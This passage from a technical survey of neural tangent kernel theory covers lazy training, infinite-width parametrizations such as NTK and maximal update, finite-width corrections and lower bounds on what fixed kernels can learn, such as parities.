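Actual training takes finite steps, so for a constant kernel and full-batch gradient descent, the factor $e^{-\lambda_i t}$ becomes $(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t$ after $t$ steps, which shrinks only if $\eta < 2/\lambda_i$. The largest eigenvalue therefore limits the learning rate, to about 0.68 in the example with two inputs. Lee and colleagues proved that below a critical learning rate, and for wide enough networks, gradient descent stays within a distance of order $1/\sqrt r$ of the path of the linearized network. The linearized network is the first-order Taylor expansion in the weights around their starting values. The result holds in both the standard and NTK parametrizations, so the effect comes from the width rather than the parametrization.

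In the linearized network, every SGD step is a combination of the training examples' gradient features, just as in full gradient descent. If SGD drives the training loss to zero, it therefore reaches the same function as full gradient descent, the kernel regression solution, despite the noise from mini-batches. The noise does affect the function before the loss reaches zero. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* compares one-example SGD with full-gradient kernel descent and obtains an additional squared difference of order $\eta$, the learning rate. To keep the optimal rate in the case considered above, the learning rate has to fall like $1/\sqrt n$, the number of steps has to grow like $n$, and the required width rises from $d\,n^{2.5}$ to $d\,n^3$. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, *Improved Overparametrization Bounds for Global Convergence of Stochastic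 Gradient Descent* (2022) proves convergence for the continuous path and then shows that mini-batch SGD with a small enough learning rate stays close to that path.

Changing the loss has a larger effect. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The softmax function computes these probabilities from the outputs. The tangent kernel still determines how the outputs change during training, with the difference between predicted and target probabilities in place of $u - y$. But the loss approaches zero only as the outputs go to infinity, which requires the weights to move arbitrarily far from their initial values.

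Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, turned this into a proof that the equivalence fails in the long run. Suppose the kernel of a ReLU network stayed near its limit forever. The smallest eigenvalue of $H(t)$ would then stay positive, the loss would go to zero, and the outputs on the training inputs would grow without bound. The kernel would then also grow without bound, which contradicts the assumption. So at any finite width, the kernel must at some time differ from its limit by at least $\lambda_{\min}/(2n^2)$ for some pair of inputs. This bound is tiny, about $5\cdot10^{-6}$ for $n = 100$ and $\lambda_{\min} = 0.1$, and the result is important only because the bound does not shrink as the width grows. The drift was much larger in their experiments. They trained a network of width 2,000 for 10,000 epochs on six points of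 a circle with alternating labels, and the outputs at all six points kept growing while the kernel moved far from its initial shape.

The theorem concerns unlimited training at a fixed width. If the training time is fixed instead, the kernel still converges to its limit as the width grows. Ji and Telgarsky rely on finite training time, since their guarantee for the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, needs only about $1/\varepsilon$ steps.

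Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, found two conditions, either of which is enough for the equivalence to hold for unlimited time. One is a penalty $\frac{\beta}{2}\|w - w_0\|^2$ on the distance from the initial weights $w_0$, with any fixed $\beta > 0$. The other is a target that gives every class a positive probability, as in label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct class to the others. With ten classes and targets of 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the rest, the loss is smallest when the correct output exceeds the others by $\ln 91 \approx 4.5$, so finite weights can minimize it. With the penalty, the network's outputs stay within order $(\log r)^q/\sqrt r$ of the linearized network's at all times and for all inputs in a bounded region, where $q$ depends on the architecture. With smoothed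 labels, the same bound holds for the predicted probabilities.

With the penalty, the trained network approximates the function $g$ that minimizes the cross-entropy on the training set plus $\frac{\beta}{2}\|g - f_0\|^2$, where the norm is the one defined by the tangent kernel. Unlike the minimizer for the squared loss, $g$ has no closed formula, but solving for its values at the training inputs determines it everywhere else.

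## When a network stays close to its linearized version

In the equivalence theorems, a network stays close to its linearized version because it is very wide. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that almost any smooth model does the same, even without great width, if its output starts at zero and we multiply that output by a large enough constant. They call this lazy training. Every smooth model follows nearly the same path as its linearized version for the first few small steps, but in lazy training the agreement lasts until training stops.

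### Comparing the loss with the derivative

Let $f(w)$ be the list of a model's outputs on the data, $Df$ its derivative with respect to the weights, and $D^2f$ its second derivative. The linearized model keeps $Df$ at its starting value. It is therefore a good stand-in if the loss $F$ falls a long way before $Df$ has changed much. One gradient step with a small learning rate $\eta$ lowers the loss by the relative amount

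$$\eta\,\frac{\|\nabla F\|^2}{F}, \qquad\text{and changes } Df \text{ by a relative amount of at most}\qquad \eta\,\frac{\|\nabla F\|\,\|D^2 f\|}{\|Df\|}.$$

For the squared loss with labels $y$, dividing the second quantity by the first gives, up to a constant factor,

$$\kappa = \|f(w_0) - y\|\;\frac{\|D^2 f(w_0)\|}{\|Df(w_0)\|^2}.$$

Training is lazy if $\kappa$ is much smaller than one, but it can also be lazy when $\kappa$ is large.

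Suppose a model with a single weight, $f(w) = w^2 - 1$, is trained from $w_0 = 1$ to output 1. Its first and second derivatives at the start are both 2, so $\kappa = 1\cdot 2/4 = 0.5$. Training ends at $w = \sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, whereas the linearized model $2(w-1)$ ends at $1.5$. The tangent kernel, the squared derivative $4w^2$, doubles during training, so this model is not lazy.

### Multiplying the output by a constant

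Now replace $f$ by $\alpha f$. Both derivatives grow by a factor of $\alpha$, and since $\|Df\|$ enters the criterion squared, $\kappa$ becomes

$$\kappa = \frac1\alpha\,\|\alpha f(w_0) - y\|\;\frac{\|D^2 f(w_0)\|}{\|Df(w_0)\|^2}.$$

If the initial output is zero, $\kappa$ shrinks like $1/\alpha$. In the example with one weight, $\alpha(w^2-1)$ reaches the target at $w = \sqrt{1 + 1/\alpha}$, and the kernel grows by the factor $1 + 1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 100$, the weight moves by half a percent, the kernel grows by one percent, and the linearized model's final weight differs from the original model's by about 0.00001. The model has only one weight, so this laziness does not come from width.

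Chizat and colleagues prove this for any model with a smooth enough derivative and $f(w_0) = 0$. They divide the loss by $\alpha^2$, which keeps the speed of learning the same for every $\alpha$, and train by gradient flow up to a fixed time $T$. With bars for the linearized model, the bounds are

$$\|w(t) - w_0\| = O\!\left(\tfrac1\alpha\right), \qquad \|w(t) - \bar w(t)\| = O\!\left(\tfrac1{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad \|\alpha f(w(t)) - \alpha \bar f(\bar w(t))\| = O\!\left(\tfrac1\alpha\right)$$

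for all $t \le T$. The weights travel a distance of order $1/\alpha$, and the gap between the two paths is smaller still by another factor of $1/\alpha$. The predictions differ by order $1/\alpha$. The proof starts from the speed of the weights, which carries a factor of $1/\alpha$. Over a fixed time they move by order $1/\alpha$, so the tangent kernel changes by the same order, and the two models' outputs drift apart at a rate of order $1/\alpha$ plus a multiple of the gap already present. Such a gap stays of order $1/\alpha$ over any fixed time.

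The constants in this general bound may grow exponentially with $T$. For the squared loss they grow only with the square of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps require an $\alpha$ a hundred times larger. The output bound holds for unlimited time if the linearized model can fit any labels and the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward at least as fast as some parabola. The squared loss is strongly convex but cross-entropy is not, which fits with Yu and colleagues' proof that a finite network's kernel eventually leaves its limit under cross-entropy.

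The initial output $f(w_0)$ must be zero because a nonzero output would grow with $\alpha$. Pairing neurons, as Daniely does, or subtracting the initial function from the model satisfies this requirement. The small multiplier in Arora and colleagues' equivalence theorem raises $\kappa$, so the theorem needs extra width.

The size of the initial weights has the same effect as $\alpha$. In a ReLU network with $q$ layers of weights and no biases, multiplying every initial weight by $\lambda$ multiplies the output by $\lambda^q$. Doubling the initial weights of a network with one hidden layer therefore makes it as lazy as multiplying its output by four would.

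### Two ways to scale a wide network

Width enters through the constant in front of the sum over neurons. Take a network with one hidden layer of $r$ neurons,

$$f(x) = \alpha(r) \sum_{i=1}^r a_i\,\sigma(\langle w_i, x\rangle),$$

with a smooth activation and independent random weights, such that each neuron's contribution averages to zero. The initial output is a sum of $r$ random terms, so its size is about $\sqrt r\,\alpha(r)$. The squared gradients of the $r$ neurons add up, so $\|Df\|^2$ is of order $r\,\alpha(r)^2$. No weight interacts with another neuron's weights in the second derivative, so $\|D^2f\|$ is only of order $\alpha(r)$. Putting these into the criterion gives

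$$\kappa \lesssim \frac{1}{\sqrt r} + \frac{1}{r\,\alpha(r)} .$$

With $\alpha(r) = 1/\sqrt r$, the scaling behind the neural tangent kernel, both terms equal $1/\sqrt r$, so the network gets lazier as it gets wider. At a width of $r = 10{,}000$, each term is 0.01. With $\alpha(r) = 1/r$, the last term equals one at every width, so the network need not become lazy.

The scaling $1/r$ makes the output an average over neurons. Changing that average by a given amount requires the typical neuron's contribution to change by about as much, so the neurons move appreciably. Under $1/\sqrt r$, a coordinated shift of size $1/\sqrt r$ in each neuron is enough. The gradient for each neuron is of order $1/r$, so the learning rate has to grow in proportion to $r$. As the width goes to infinity, training approaches the mean-field limit, in which a partial differential equation describes how the distribution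 of the neurons' weights evolves.

Scaling and width do not guarantee that a network stays close to its linearized version if its neurons' initial contributions fail to cancel. Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, studied models that write a large array of numbers as a sum of $H$ products. They found that such a model can have an NTK limit if the factors in each product are separate weights, but not if they are all the same weight. For a single entry of the array, separate weights give the output $\sum_k u_k v_k$, which starts as a sum of terms with random signs that largely cancel. A shared weight gives the output $\sum_k u_k^2$, which starts large and positive, and its tangent kernel is $4\sum_k u_k^2$, four times the output. If training moves this output to a much smaller target, the kernel shrinks by the same factor, however many terms there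 are.

### The teacher-student experiment

Chizat and colleagues tested how much lazy training hurts performance on a problem whose target function they knew. A "teacher" network with three ReLU neurons and random weights produced the labels for inputs drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in 100 dimensions. They trained a "student" network of the same form, but with more neurons, on these labels with the squared loss.

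In one experiment, the student had 50 neurons, was trained on 1,000 examples, and had an initial output of zero. Chizat and colleagues varied the standard deviation of the initial weights, which has the same effect as varying $\alpha$. Over ten runs, the test error rose as the initial weights grew, until it levelled off at the error of the linearized model. They also recorded the lowest test error during training, in case the lazy networks did badly only because they had trained for too long.

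In a two-dimensional version with 20 neurons and 15 examples, the student's neurons move until they point in the teacher's directions if the initial weights are small, but fit the examples almost perfectly while hardly moving if the weights are large. The lazy student has to build the teacher's three neurons from its random initial directions, and in 100 dimensions random directions are rarely close to the teacher's.

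Another experiment varied the width $r$. As the student got wider, its test error became high with the factor $1/\sqrt r$ but stayed close to zero with $1/r$. A further run used 50 neurons and a fresh batch of examples at every step, so the student could not overfit. Lazy students still ended with a higher loss than non-lazy ones. This agrees with a theorem that lazy training of a model with too few weights ends at a local minimum, which may not be the best one.

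These tasks favour feature learning, since everything to be learned lies in three directions. Chizat and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and concluded that laziness is unlikely to explain the success of deep learning. They accept that networks with standard initialization become lazy as they get wider, but think the networks that perform well are far from that limit.

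### Feature learning or a fixed kernel

Deep networks allow many more scalings, because each layer can have its own initial weight size and learning rate. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classified these scalings for fully connected networks. In their family of parametrizations, every layer has a multiplier and an initial weight size, the network has a learning rate, and each of these is a power of the width $r$. Changing a layer's multiplier while keeping its initial weights the same is equivalent to changing its learning rate, so we can describe each parametrization using only initial sizes and layerwise learning rates.

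They keep only parametrizations that are stable, meaning that activations and outputs stay bounded as the width grows, and nontrivial, meaning that training changes the function at all. Their theorem says that the infinite-width limit of any such parametrization does exactly one of two things. Either the last hidden layer's response to some input changes during training by an amount that does not vanish with width, or SGD follows a fixed kernel $K$,

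$$f_{t+1}(x) = f_t(x) - \eta\,K(x, x_t)\,\ell'\big(f_t(x_t), y_t\big),$$

where $(x_t, y_t)$ is the example at step $t$ and $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction.

The theorem applies to networks with tanh or a smooth version of the ReLU, trained for a number of steps that does not grow with the width. It requires a nonlinear activation. If we train only the first layer of a linear network, the output is linear in the trainable weights, so a fixed kernel describes training exactly even though the hidden layer changes.

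The size of one update shows which parametrizations keep a network close to its linearized version. The backward signal reaching a hidden neuron is proportional to the last layer's weights. If these are of order $1/\sqrt r$, as in the NTK parametrization, one step changes each hidden neuron's input by order $1/\sqrt r$. This change is on the order of one percent at width $r = 10{,}000$ and vanishes in the infinite-width limit. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, starts the last layer at order $1/r$ and raises the hidden layers' learning rates by a factor of $r$, so each hidden neuron's input changes by order one. It is called maximal because every layer moves as much as it can without making the network unstable.

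| Parametrization | Initial last-layer weights | Learning rate, first layer | Learning rate, middle layers | Learning rate, last layer | Change in hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $1/\sqrt r$ | $1/r$ | $1/r$ | $1/r$ | $1/\sqrt r$ |
| NTK | $1/\sqrt r$ | $1$ | $1/r$ | $1/r$ | $1/\sqrt r$ |
| Maximal update | $1/r$ | $r$ | $1$ | $1/r$ | $1$ |

In all three, the first layer's weights start at order 1 and the middle layers' weights at order $1/\sqrt r$. With one hidden layer, the maximal update parametrization is equivalent to the mean-field scaling. Common software uses standard parametrization by default. Yang and Hu show that the learning rate in standard parametrization has to shrink like $1/r$ to keep the outputs from blowing up, and that this rate leads to a fixed kernel.

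The theorem implies that pretraining is useless in a kernel limit. If pretraining leaves the last hidden layer's kernel unchanged, a new output layer trained on top of it gains nothing. Yang and Hu prove that the same holds when the whole network continues to train on the new task. A limit that learns features always starts from an output of zero. The theorem also rules out an infinite-width limit that follows a kernel plus higher-order corrections, so such corrections exist only at finite width or when depth grows along with width. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the dichotomy to adaptive optimizers, which rescale each weight's update according to past gradients. The fixed kernel then becomes a nonlinear operator, and pretraining remains useless in that regime.

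Yang and Hu's theorem excludes networks whose outputs diverge, because its stability condition requires the outputs to stay bounded. In a doctoral thesis at Tübingen, Haas notes that the best learning rates for standard parametrization decay much more slowly with width than the theory predicts. Haas attributes this to the cross-entropy loss, under which training remains stable at large learning rates even though the outputs diverge. The hidden layers then continue to learn features in the infinite-width limit.

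The choice of parametrization affects even networks of ordinary size. In the Kempner Institute's *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 for a few epochs lost accuracy as their channel count rose above 64 under the NTK parametrization. The scaling caused this drop, since parametrizations that preserve feature learning avoid it. Microsoft Research's *µTransfer* uses the maximal update parametrization to tune settings such as the learning rate on a small model and carry them over to a much larger one.

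### Infinite width without a fixed kernel

Networks in the NTK limit often predict worse than ordinary finite networks. This could be because they are infinitely wide or because their kernel is fixed, and testing an infinitely wide network that learns features can separate the two explanations. Yang and Hu computed such limits for Word2Vec, which learns word vectors from the surrounding text, and for Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters with few examples of each. On both tasks the feature-learning limit beat the NTK and the finite networks, and the finite networks came closer to its performance as they got wider.

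Those networks were shallow or linear, because the exact maximal update limit is hard to compute for deep nonlinear ones. Yang, Santacroce and Hu (2022), in *Efficient Computation of Deep, Nonlinear, Infinite-Width Neural Networks that Learn Features*, made this easier by projecting each gradient onto a low-dimensional space before applying it. The infinite random matrices then stay unchanged, and the computer stores only the vectors that training appends to them. Storage grows in proportion to the number of steps, and running time in proportion to its square.

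On CIFAR-10 this limit outperformed finite networks trained in the normal way, and Yang and colleagues report that it closed the gap left by the NTK. Infinite width did not reduce the accuracy of the fully connected networks in this comparison, which suggests that the NTK was less accurate because its kernel is fixed. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the projection also changes the training algorithm, and the finite networks were trained without it.

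*Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network* (2024) includes an experiment on CIFAR-10 that changes only the scaling of ReLU networks with one hidden layer. With Kaiming initialization, a standard rule for the size of the starting weights, rescaling the network so that it learned features raised test accuracy by about 5%. With Xavier initialization, another common rule, rescaling the network into the kernel regime lowered accuracy by about 10%.

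Feature learning may not explain all of the advantage that finite networks have over NTKs. *Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024) reports that NTKs perform worse than finite networks even when the finite networks cannot learn features, and attributes part of the gap to the weak optimizers used in the usual infinite-width constructions. *Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning* (2023) cites a large study in which infinite-width kernels systematically beat finite fully connected networks, while finite convolutional networks often beat their kernels. It also cites an analysis of why infinitely wide fully connected networks do worse in the mean-field regime than in the lazy one. Whether feature learning helps therefore depends on the architecture and the task.

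A limit that learns features can still end in a kernel formula. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) derives predictors of the form

$$f(x) = \psi\Big(\sum_j a_j K(x, x_j)\Big),$$

where $\psi$ is a fixed nonlinear function, the sum runs over the training examples, and $K$ depends on the training data. The guarantees for kernel regression do not carry over directly, since they assume a kernel chosen before anyone has seen the labels.

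In the lazy regime, adding a tiny penalty on the squared distance from the initial weights leaves the solution of gradient flow unchanged. Plenk and colleagues used this penalty to keep a classifier near its linearized version. In *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*, Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026) prove that once the network learns features, the penalty shifts the solution even as its strength goes to zero. Their smallest example is the model $w_1w_2x$ with one data point, $x = 1$, $y = 1$. If the weights start at $(1, 0)$, gradient flow ends at about $(1.27, 0.79)$, while a vanishing penalty slowly pulls them on to the closest perfect fit, at about $(1.38, 0.72)$. Both points give the same predictions in this model, but in a real network two solutions that agree on the training data can differ on new inputs.

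*Dynamically Stable Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Classifiers* (2020) compared a network of width 128 with its NTK and mean-field limits as it learned to separate two CIFAR-10 classes. The NTK limit predicted the network's outputs well for only the first 20 steps. The mean-field limit was far off at first, because its initial output is zero and a real network's is not, but after about 80 steps it was closer than the NTK limit. Correcting the mean-field limit for the initial output gave a good match throughout.

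### Finite width and the ratio of depth to width

A finite network with the NTK parametrization differs from the infinite-width limit because its initial kernel is random and because the kernel changes during training. Both effects shrink with width and grow with depth.

The effect of depth on the randomness is easiest to see in the length of the signal that passes through a ReLU network. With the normalized ReLU, each layer multiplies the signal's average squared size by the mean of $r$ independent random numbers, each with mean one and variance five. That factor has variance $5/r$, so the expected value of its square is $1 + 5/r$. The factors of different layers are independent, and after $D$ layers the expected square of their product is

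$$\left(1 + \frac5r\right)^D \approx e^{5D/r}.$$

The mean of the product stays at one, but its standard deviation depends on the ratio of depth to width, $D/r$. The standard deviation is about 23% of the mean for 10 layers of width 1,000, and about 81% for either 10 layers of width 100 or 100 layers of width 1,000.

Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the tangent kernel of a ReLU network behaves in the same way. For a fixed input $x$,

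$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\Theta(x,x)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\Theta(x,x)\big]^2} \;\text{ is of order }\; e^{5D/r},$$

up to constant factors. If depth and width go to infinity together, the kernel therefore remains random, however wide the network becomes. Hanin and Nica also computed how much the first SGD step on one example changes this kernel value. With the squared loss and input dimension $d$, the average relative change per unit of learning rate is of order

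$$\frac{D^2}{r\,d}\,e^{5D/r}.$$

At fixed depth, the relative change in the kernel falls like $1/r$ as the width $r$ grows, the rate that Lee and colleagues measured in their MNIST networks. When depth grows along with width and input dimension, the change does not vanish, so the kernel can adapt to the data. However, very deep, narrow networks are hard to train because their gradients are unstable. Hanin and Nica therefore conjecture a regime of "weak feature learning" where the ratio $D/r$ of depth to width is small but not zero, and a network is stable enough to train but still flexible enough to learn from the data.

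*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) builds on this idea with a systematic expansion around the infinite-width limit. The corrections grow with the ratio of depth to width, and the leading one already lets the features depend on the data. Following training to this order requires knowing how the tangent kernel changes as the weights move. Its rate of change depends on a kernel of three inputs, whose own rate of change depends on a kernel of four inputs, and so on. At order $1/r$, where $r$ is the width, the chain stops after the three-input and four-input kernels.

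Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) simplify these laborious calculations in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, using diagrams like those physicists use for interacting particles. For networks with GELU activations, a smooth relative of the ReLU, they compared the first-order corrections with averages over up to a million random networks. The corrected formulas matched these averages at widths of about 20 and above. For ReLU networks, the average of $\Theta(x,x)$ needs no correction at any width, but individual networks still vary around that average by the amount Hanin and Nica computed.

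The scatter by itself increases error. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022) found that finite lazy networks always did worse than their infinite-width counterparts when learning polynomials. The difference appeared once the number of training examples reached about the square root of the width, which is only 100 at width 10,000. Changes in the kernel during training can more than make up for this. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) found realistic settings in which a finite network's error falls faster with the number of examples than that of kernel regression with either the infinite-width kernel or the network's own kernel at initialization.

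## What a fixed kernel cannot learn from few examples

A network that stays close to its linearized version learns no more from its examples than kernel regression does. How much kernel regression learns depends on the kernel's eigenvalues. The architecture and the input distribution determine these eigenvalues, so we can compute them before seeing any labels. They also determine the order in which kernel regression learns the parts of a target function.

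### Eigenvalues and the order of learning

During training, a wide network learns each eigenvector of its kernel matrix at a separate rate. Something similar holds for the whole input distribution as the number of examples grows. An eigenfunction $\varphi_i$ of a kernel $\kappa$, with eigenvalue $\mu_i$, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\kappa(x,z)\,\varphi_i(z)\big] = \mu_i\,\varphi_i(x),$$

where the average runs over a random input $z$. The eigenfunctions are orthonormal under the distribution of the inputs. A target splits into components, $f = \sum_i a_i\varphi_i$, and its squared kernel norm is $\sum_i a_i^2/\mu_i$. A component of a given size therefore adds more to the norm if its eigenvalue is small.

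Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for the average result of kernel regression with $p$ examples. On average, the learned function contains component $i$ in the proportion

$$\frac{p\mu_i}{p\mu_i + \tau}, \qquad\text{where } \tau \text{ solves}\qquad \tau = \lambda + \sum_i \frac{\tau\mu_i}{\tau + p\mu_i}$$

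and $\lambda$ is the price of a large norm. The number $\tau$ is roughly $\lambda$ plus the sum of the eigenvalues whose components are still missing. Components with $p\mu_i$ far above $\tau$ are nearly complete, and those with $p\mu_i$ far below it are nearly absent. If the labels have no noise, the average squared error is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_i a_i^2\left(\frac{\tau}{\tau + p\mu_i}\right)^2, \qquad \gamma = \sum_i \frac{p\mu_i^2}{(\tau+p\mu_i)^2}.$$

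Suppose a kernel has $N$ eigenfunctions, all with eigenvalue $1/N$, and $\lambda = 0$. Then $\tau = 1 - p/N$, and for a target with a mean square of one the error is exactly $1 - p/N$. The error falls linearly with the number of examples $p$ and reaches zero only when there are as many examples as eigenfunctions.

The formula comes from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but it closely matched experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, even with very few examples.

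### Parities and the dimension argument

For some families of targets, no choice of eigenvalues helps, and the proof is short. Take inputs with $n$ independent coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A parity is the product of $k$ chosen coordinates, such as $x_3x_{17}x_{40}$ for $k = 3$. It equals $1$ if an even number of the chosen coordinates are $-1$, and $-1$ otherwise. There are $\binom nk$ parities of size $k$. When two different parities are multiplied, the shared coordinates cancel because $x_i^2 = 1$, and at least one other coordinate remains, so the product averages to zero. The parities are therefore orthonormal.

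Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, gives the argument in a general form and traces it back at least to work by Andrew Barron in 1993. After $p$ examples, a kernel method returns a function

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^p \alpha_j\,\kappa(x_j, x).$$

The labels affect only the coefficients $\alpha_j$. Whatever the target, $f$ lies in the span $W$ of the $p$ functions $\kappa(x_j,\cdot)$. Let $u_1,\dots,u_q$ be an orthonormal basis of $W$, with $q \le p$. The function in $W$ closest to a parity $\chi$ is its projection onto $W$, and the squared error of that projection is

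$$1 - \sum_{i=1}^q \langle u_i, \chi\rangle^2 .$$

Now add up the subtracted terms over all parities of size $k$. For each $u_i$, the squared inner products with orthonormal functions sum to at most the squared length of $u_i$, which is one. The total over all parities is therefore at most $q \le p$, and the squared error averaged over them is at least

$$1 - \frac{p}{\binom nk}.$$

With $n = 100$ and $k = 5$, there are 75,287,520 parities. After a million examples, the average error is still at least 0.986, while always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Reducing the average error to 0.1 takes at least 67.8 million examples.

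The labels contain far more information than this. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong parities, so checking all 75 million candidates against 40 examples would almost certainly identify the right one. Choosing the inputs makes the parity even easier to find. If input $i$ has $-1$ in position $i$ and $+1$ everywhere else, its label is $-1$ exactly when coordinate $i$ belongs to the parity, so 100 such inputs identify the parity. This choice does not help a kernel method, because the proof holds for any choice of inputs. Hsu credits Sébastien Bubeck with pointing out this contrast, which persists when some labels are wrong.

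The kernels of real architectures can do much worse than the bound. Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, ran regression on parities with the tangent kernel of a deep ReLU network with biases:

| Coordinates | Parity size | Parities of that size | Examples | Lower bound on average error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 4,060 | 2,000 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
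| 30 | 3 | 4,060 | 5,000 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 30 | 4 | 27,405 | 10,000 | 0.64 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 3 | 19,600 | 5,000 | 0.74 | 1.02 |
| 50 | 4 | 230,300 | 5,000 | 0.98 | 1.09 |

The second row has more examples than parities, but the error is still 0.76. The tangent kernel has to divide its eigenvalues among parities of every size. The eigenvalues of the larger parities stay in the sum $\tau$, which slows the learning of the smaller parities.

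### What the bound assumes

A kernel can beat the bound on a particular parity. For example, the kernel $\chi(x)\chi(z)$, built from one parity $\chi$, learns $\chi$ from a single example but can learn nothing else. The proof limits only the total over all parities. With $p$ examples, the fractions of each parity's signal that a kernel captures add up to at most $p$.

The lower bound on the average error also applies to the expected error on each parity of size $k$ if the kernel's value stays the same when we reorder the coordinates of both inputs in the same way. Kernels that depend only on $\langle x,z\rangle$ have this property, including both kernels of a fully connected network. Reordering can turn any parity of size $k$ into any other, and it does not change the distribution of uniform random training inputs. The expected error is therefore the same for all parities of size $k$, and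 it is at least $1 - p/\binom nk$. A convolutional kernel lacks this symmetry, so it can favour products of adjacent coordinates over products of scattered coordinates.

The parities are orthogonal because the inputs are uniform. If each coordinate is $+1$ with probability 0.75, the product of $x_1$ with a parity of size five that contains it averages $0.5^4 \approx 0.06$, so even a linear function is slightly correlated with the parity. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) analyses the case where a small share $\alpha$ of the inputs is biased in this way. A linear kernel can then lower the loss from $\tfrac12$ to at best $\tfrac12 - \tfrac\alpha2$.

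Hsu's general theorem covers targets that are only nearly orthogonal, but its bound weakens quickly as their inner products grow. For $N$ targets that all have inner product $c$ with one another, the required number of examples drops from $(1-\varepsilon)N$ to about $(1-\varepsilon)N/(1+cN)$. With 75 million targets and $c = 0.001$, that is only about 1,000. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) shows that if the number of almost-orthogonal targets grows faster than any power of $n$, no kernel class of polynomial size can approximate all of them even weakly.

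The argument also requires the functions $\kappa(x_j,\cdot)$ to be independent of the target. They may be random, so the argument covers a finite network whose hidden layers stay at their random starting weights. The output of such a network lies in a span with one dimension per neuron in the last hidden layer, so even with unlimited data, it needs 67.8 million of those neurons to reach an average error of 0.1 in the example above. The argument does not apply to a network whose features change in response to the labels, and SGD does train ordinary networks to learn parities of a few coordinates.

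Finally, the bound is on squared error. The function $0.01\,\chi$ has a squared error of 0.98 as an approximation to $\chi$, yet its sign is right on every input. The parity bound therefore leaves open whether some fixed kernel could classify parities well from fewer examples. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, prove bounds of this type for random feature maps in general. They point out that proving a strong bound on classification error with the same technique would settle a long-standing question about circuit complexity.

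### Inputs in many dimensions

The same counting works for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions. For any kernel that depends only on $\langle x,z\rangle$, the eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics, which are polynomials grouped by degree. Rotating the inputs mixes the harmonics of one degree among themselves and leaves the kernel unchanged, so all harmonics of the same degree have the same eigenvalue. There are roughly $d^\ell/\ell!$ harmonics of degree $\ell$. In 100 dimensions, there are 100 of degree one, 5,049 of degree two, 171,600 of degree three and 4.4 million of degree four. The eigenvalues add up to $\kappa(x,x)$, so for a normalized kernel the eigenvalue at degree $\ell$ is at most of order $d^{-\ell}$.

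*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proves that if the number of examples lies between $d^{\ell}$ and $d^{\ell+1}$, and is not too close to either, no kernel method of this type can do better than the best polynomial of degree $\ell$. Kernel regression achieves that error if the kernel has enough weight on the degrees up to $\ell$. Any small enough ridge penalty $\lambda$ works, so fitting the labels almost exactly does no harm in this setting. As the number of examples grows, the error falls in steps, one for each degree. Canatar and colleagues found that while kernel regression is learning one degree, the higher-degree parts of the target act like noise in the labels.

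For example, if the inputs have length $\sqrt d$, the target $x_1^3 - 3x_1$ depends on only one coordinate but is almost orthogonal to all polynomials of degree two or less. A kernel method therefore does no better than predicting zero until it has close to $d^3$ examples, which is a million when $d = 100$. The theorem applies to the tangent kernel of a fully connected network of any depth because, for inputs of equal length, that kernel depends only on the angle between them.

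Unlike the parity average, this result holds for each fixed target as $d$ grows. *Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent* (2023) gives a version with explicit constants for a polynomial of degree $k$ in a single direction. The error stays above a constant, with probability at least one half, if the number of examples is below

$$\frac{d^k}{(8k)^{3k+1}(\ln d)^{k+2}} .$$

For $k = 4$ this number stays below one until $d$ reaches several million, so although the formula shows the growth with $d^k$, it gives no usable value for ordinary dimensions.

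Ghorbani and colleagues also studied infinitely many examples with a limited width $r$. When $r$ is between $d^\ell$ and $d^{\ell+1}$, random features fit a polynomial of degree $\ell$, and the tangent features of the hidden weights fit one of degree $\ell+1$. The tangent features gain a degree because each neuron supplies $d$ features. With equal numbers of trainable weights, the two models do equally well. In simulations with up to 100 dimensions and a shifted ReLU, random features failed to beat a constant prediction on the quadratic target $\sum_{i\le d/2} x_i^2 - \sum_{i>d/2}x_i^2$. The tangent features learned it but failed on the cubic $\sum_i (x_i^3 - 3x_i)$. Without the shift, a single layer of ReLU features would have no components of odd degree above one.

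### The cost of a single ReLU neuron

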